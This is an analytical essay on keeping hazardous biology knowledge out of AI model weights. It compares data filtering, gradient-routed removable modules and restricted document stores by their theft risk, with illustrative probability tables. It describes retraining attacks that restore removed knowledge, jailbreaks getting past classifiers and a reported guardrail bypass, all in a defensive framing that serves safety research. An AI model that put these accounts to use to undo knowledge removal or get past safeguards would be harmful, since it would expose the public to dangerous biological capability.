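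Research on these ideas mostly addresses what users can get out of a model. Rathi and Radford consider filtering the safer option for now because safeguards added after training are so weak. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models for different users the "gold standard" of access control, but think training them would cost too much at frontier scale. How well each arrangement would resist theft has to be inferred from its design.

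### What would the developer do otherwise?

Theft is more dangerous when a developer has an unfiltered specialist model than when it has only a filtered one, because a thief who takes the specialist model doesn't have to restore the missing knowledge. Good security makes theft of the specialist model less likely, but there was no chance of it before the developer trained that model.

Building only the filtered model may still leave something to steal. The developer may have kept the documents it removed. Some of the professionals who wanted the specialist model may also turn to another company's unfiltered model for their work. The hazardous weights would then still exist, under security that the first developer can't control.

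The answer is different when the alternative is one unfiltered model for everyone, which seems closer to what some leading developers do now. In September 2026 the American radio station WDBO quoted an Anthropic report on the company's biology safeguards. The report described Anthropic's 2025 models as far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but gave no such assurance for its current ones. Anthropic has therefore restricted a wide range of dual-use biology queries on the newer models. Blocking those queries would make little sense if the models couldn't help with them, so the weights probably contain some of the knowledge.

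A popular model may run in many data centres, some of them owned by cloud companies, and each one needs a copy of the weights. If the developer filters the public model and moves the hazardous knowledge to a specialist one, most of those data centres will hold only the filtered version, so a thief who breaks into one of them gets only that. The engineers who maintain the public service and the researchers who experiment on its model also lose access to the hazardous weights.

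The developer can also shorten the time during which a hazardous model could be stolen, by training the filtered model first and adding the hazardous material at the end. Training a large model takes months and produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished weights. With this order, the earlier checkpoints haven't been trained on the hazardous material.

All this assumes the filter works. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data, so the filter treated every unlabelled document as harmless. They scored the models against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it does so as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. A developer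 with such a poor filter would still have much of the hazardous knowledge on its public servers, and the specialist model would be one more place to steal it from.

### How to make knowledge removable

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program calculates a small correction, called a gradient, for each weight. Normally every text can change every weight, so what the model learns about virology is spread across all the weights. Gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights a text may change. If virology texts change only certain weights, deleting those weights should remove most of what the model learned from those texts.

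*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Whenever one of 20 tokens such as "virus", "influenza" or "vaccine" appeared, the training program directed the update to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. The researchers later removed those units and retrained the model on some virology data. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology texts but only 0.032 higher on ordinary educational web pages, so the 20 tokens were enough to capture part of a much wider subject.

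Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and called their version selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- A text labelled as hazardous changes only the removable weights.
- When the model reads a text labelled as safe, the program sets the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
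- An unlabelled text trains the whole model in the normal way.

At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero. A copy saved before this step still contains the knowledge, so one training run produces two models. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to trusted users for work such as medical research or biosecurity.

The method was tested on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with ordinary biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. In each layer, the removable part was only one of the 32 attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP, the layer's other main component.

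After removing that part, they retrained the model on biology until it was as good as a model that had never lost the subject. This attack took 350 steps and 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data, where biology made up 3.7%. Retraining took equally long after strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took only 50 steps after RMU, a method for making a finished model forget a subject. Building the model with a removable part slowed its general training by about 5%.

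Gradient masking also works better than filtering when the developer fails to label some of the texts. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to the removable weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The removable weights had already specialised in Spanish, so they absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories.

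### Modules with an on-off switch

Roland and colleagues, who work mostly at the company AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic, built a version called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds a small module for each hazardous subject to every layer of the model. The layer's MLP, which they call the core, is always on. For an input h, the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

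Each m is a switch, set to 1 to include a module and 0 to leave it out.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict it. The training program always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. When the text is ordinary, the program always updates the core. A fifth of the time, it also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

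The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion of general material. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a filtered model. When the researchers left half the data unlabelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for the filtered models.

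The evidence is limited. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Tse and colleagues describe the approach as demonstrated only at small scale. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect how well they would advise a virologist. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Their post on Anthropic's alignment blog adds that larger models still know more about the removed subjects than smaller ones do, even though they fall further behind ordinary models of the same size. Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

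### A small part is easier to carry out

Two of the three goals in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* are to limit access to dual-use capabilities as precisely as possible and to let trusted users keep that access. Limiting access more precisely means less material has to be kept secret, and a smaller amount is easier to steal.

At 16 bits per parameter, a module in the 800-million-parameter model takes up about 98 MB (49.2 million parameters), and a module in the 5-billion-parameter model takes up about 700 MB (351.3 million parameters). The removable part in the Wikipedia experiment would take up less than 16 MB, which is small enough to send as an email attachment.

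If modules stayed at 7% of the model's size, the virology module for a 500-billion-parameter model would take up about 18 GB at 4 bits per parameter. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about four hours, compared with more than two days for the whole model. The developer would therefore need to base its output limit on the size of the module, because a limit based on the whole model would be far too high.

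The module is useless without the right general model, because it learned to work with that model's internal signals. This gives some protection if the developer keeps both pieces private and stores them separately. If the developer instead publishes the general model with the modules deleted, as Roland and colleagues suggest, that protection is lost because a thief needs to steal only the small file.

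The risk of theft also depends on where the developer keeps the module. GRAM saves money because one set of servers can handle every user and switch the modules on for users entitled to them. But a module that is switched off is still in the server's memory or on its disk. If every public server has a copy, a thief has as many places to find the hazardous knowledge as with one unfiltered model. Members of the public still couldn't get it with a clever prompt, since the module would be off while the model answered them. To protect against theft too, the developer would have to load the module only on the servers for vetted users and give up some of the savings.

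Separate modules have one advantage over a specialist model trained on every hazardous subject. A server for virologists needs only the virology module, so a thief who breaks into it doesn't get the cybersecurity knowledge. Users who need several subjects wouldn't lose much, because GRAM predicted virology text about as well with all four modules on as with one.

A specialist model can also leave a small file to steal if the developer builds it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning all the weights would avoid this. Roland and colleagues found that LoRA add-ons of similar size worked about as well as GRAM in most tests, but interfered with each other when combined. Either way, Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

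### Restricted documents

EleutherAI suggests restricted databases. A vetted user asks for certain documents, and the filtered model reads them as part of the prompt. The weights are no more dangerous than those of the public model, and the developer can run them anywhere.

The document store becomes the target. Like the documents that a filter removes, it is easy to copy. A thief can read it or use it with any open-weight model. Rathi and Radford think that very capable models might learn what they lack from a few examples, perhaps found with a search tool. If so, the stolen documents would become more useful as open-weight models improved.

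On the other hand, the developer can hand documents out a few at a time. EleutherAI's collection had 24,453 documents, which average about 12,500 tokens, or 50 kilobytes of text. A project that needs 20 documents uses about 1 MB, less than 0.1% of the collection. Someone who hijacks that project's account gets those 20 documents, and the developer knows which ones. Someone who hijacks an account on a specialist model can draw on everything the model learned in training.

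The developer can also see what the model is reading. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues notes that the host of a closed model could check the text in the prompt and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. The commenter adds that feeding a model millions of tokens of virology takes much more computing than using knowledge it already has. Rathi and Radford similarly say that filtered models in general give a monitor more to examine when they have to work out an unfamiliar subject step by step.

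The main drawback is that the document store has to stay online. A developer with a specialist model can move the documents to offline storage after training, but a virologist who doesn't know which paper holds the answer needs to search the whole collection. Twenty papers in a prompt are also a poor substitute for a model that has learned the field. This arrangement suits users with narrow questions, and it is safest if the store leaves out unpublished results, which a thief couldn't find elsewhere.

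### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a 3% chance each year of losing its copy of the specialist model to a thief. If it offers only hosted access, no other copies exist, so the total risk is 3%. If 20 partner sites also hold the weights and each has a 2% annual chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98²⁰, or about 35%. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent.

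Including the single unfiltered model requires splitting the 3% into two parts. The central systems, where the developer trains and stores its models, have a 2.5% chance of a theft each year, and each cluster that serves users adds 0.5%. The specialist model needs one cluster, so its risk is 1 − 0.975 × 0.995, or about 3%. A public model that runs on 20 clusters has a risk of 1 − 0.975 × 0.995²⁰, or about 12%.

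| Where the hazardous knowledge is | Yearly chance of theft or leak |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (filtered model only, removed documents deleted) | 0% |
| Hosted specialist model on one cluster | 3% |
| Removable part on one cluster | 3% |
| Document store, guarded as well as the specialist model | 3% |
| One unfiltered model on 20 clusters | 12% |
| Removable part on all 20 clusters | 12% |
| Specialist model with 5 partner sites | 12% |
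| Specialist model with 20 partner sites | 35% |

On these inputs, a hosted specialist model is riskier than having no hazardous model but much safer than putting the knowledge in the public model. Adding partner sites quickly raises the risk, and with about five of them the specialist model is as exposed as the single unfiltered model. If each partner had only a 0.5% chance of a leak, it would take about 20 partners to reach that level.

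### Adding jailbreaks

The table counts only stolen or leaked copies, which makes the single unfiltered model look safer than it is, because anybody with an account can try to talk it out of its refusals. According to Rathi and Radford, people can find jailbreaks with few resources even for models protected by classifiers. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, reports that someone "apparently" got past the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release. That report is second-hand and cautiously worded, so it shows little about how often jailbreaks succeed in biology.

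A jailbreak does less damage than a theft because it yields a limited number of answers. Suppose the single unfiltered model suffers one serious jailbreak a year that does 10% as much harm as a stolen copy. If a 1% chance of theft counts as one point, jailbreaks add 10 points to the 12 for theft, for a total of 22. The hosted specialist model has 3 points for theft and perhaps 1 for misuse by its vetted users. The version with 20 partners is still the worst, with 35 points.

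That order changes if jailbreaks are more harmful. Once each jailbreak does about a quarter as much harm as a stolen copy, the single unfiltered model reaches 37 points, which is worse than even the specialist model with 20 partners. The case for a separate model is therefore stronger for a developer that expects frequent, serious jailbreaks than for one that trusts its classifiers.

### A labelled target and a smaller team

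A separate model known for its virology may attract thieves who would have ignored an ordinary chatbot. However, a single unfiltered model is hardly a secret either, since it already attracts commercial thieves and anyone who wants its virology knowledge can test what it knows.

The evidence is thin and concerns access to models, not to their weights. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview was looking for unreleased models, which suggests that restricted models have some appeal. But the companies that distilled Claude at scale used versions they could easily access, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the restricted ones.

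In the worked example, if the label doubles the number of equally good attempts on the specialist model, the model's yearly risk rises from 3% to about 6%. The label would have to attract about four times the original number of attempts to raise the risk to the single unfiltered model's 12% and cancel the benefit of having fewer copies.

A small specialist team may also guard its model less well. It could lack experienced security staff, or use a separate system that nobody else in the company checks. If this made each attempt twice as likely to succeed and the label doubled the number of attempts, the risk would rise to about 11%, nearly as high as for the single unfiltered model. Together, the two weaknesses are a serious objection, though neither would be enough alone at these levels.

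The developer can do more to reduce the risk from the team than the risk from the label. It can put the specialist model under the company's main security team and store it behind the same defences as its other models. A small team also has fewer people who could steal the weights. If 200 people can reach the weights and each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 18%. With 20 people, it is 2%. The smaller group would be the greater risk only if each member were more than about ten times as likely to steal the weights.

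The number of clusters may matter less than the example assumes. If thieves can get the weights only through the central systems, a public model on 20 clusters is no easier to steal than a specialist model on one, and both have a yearly risk of about 3%. If the specialist model's label then attracts any extra attention from thieves, that model is more likely to be stolen than the public one. The remaining reason to separate them would be to keep the public from reaching the specialist knowledge through jailbreaks.
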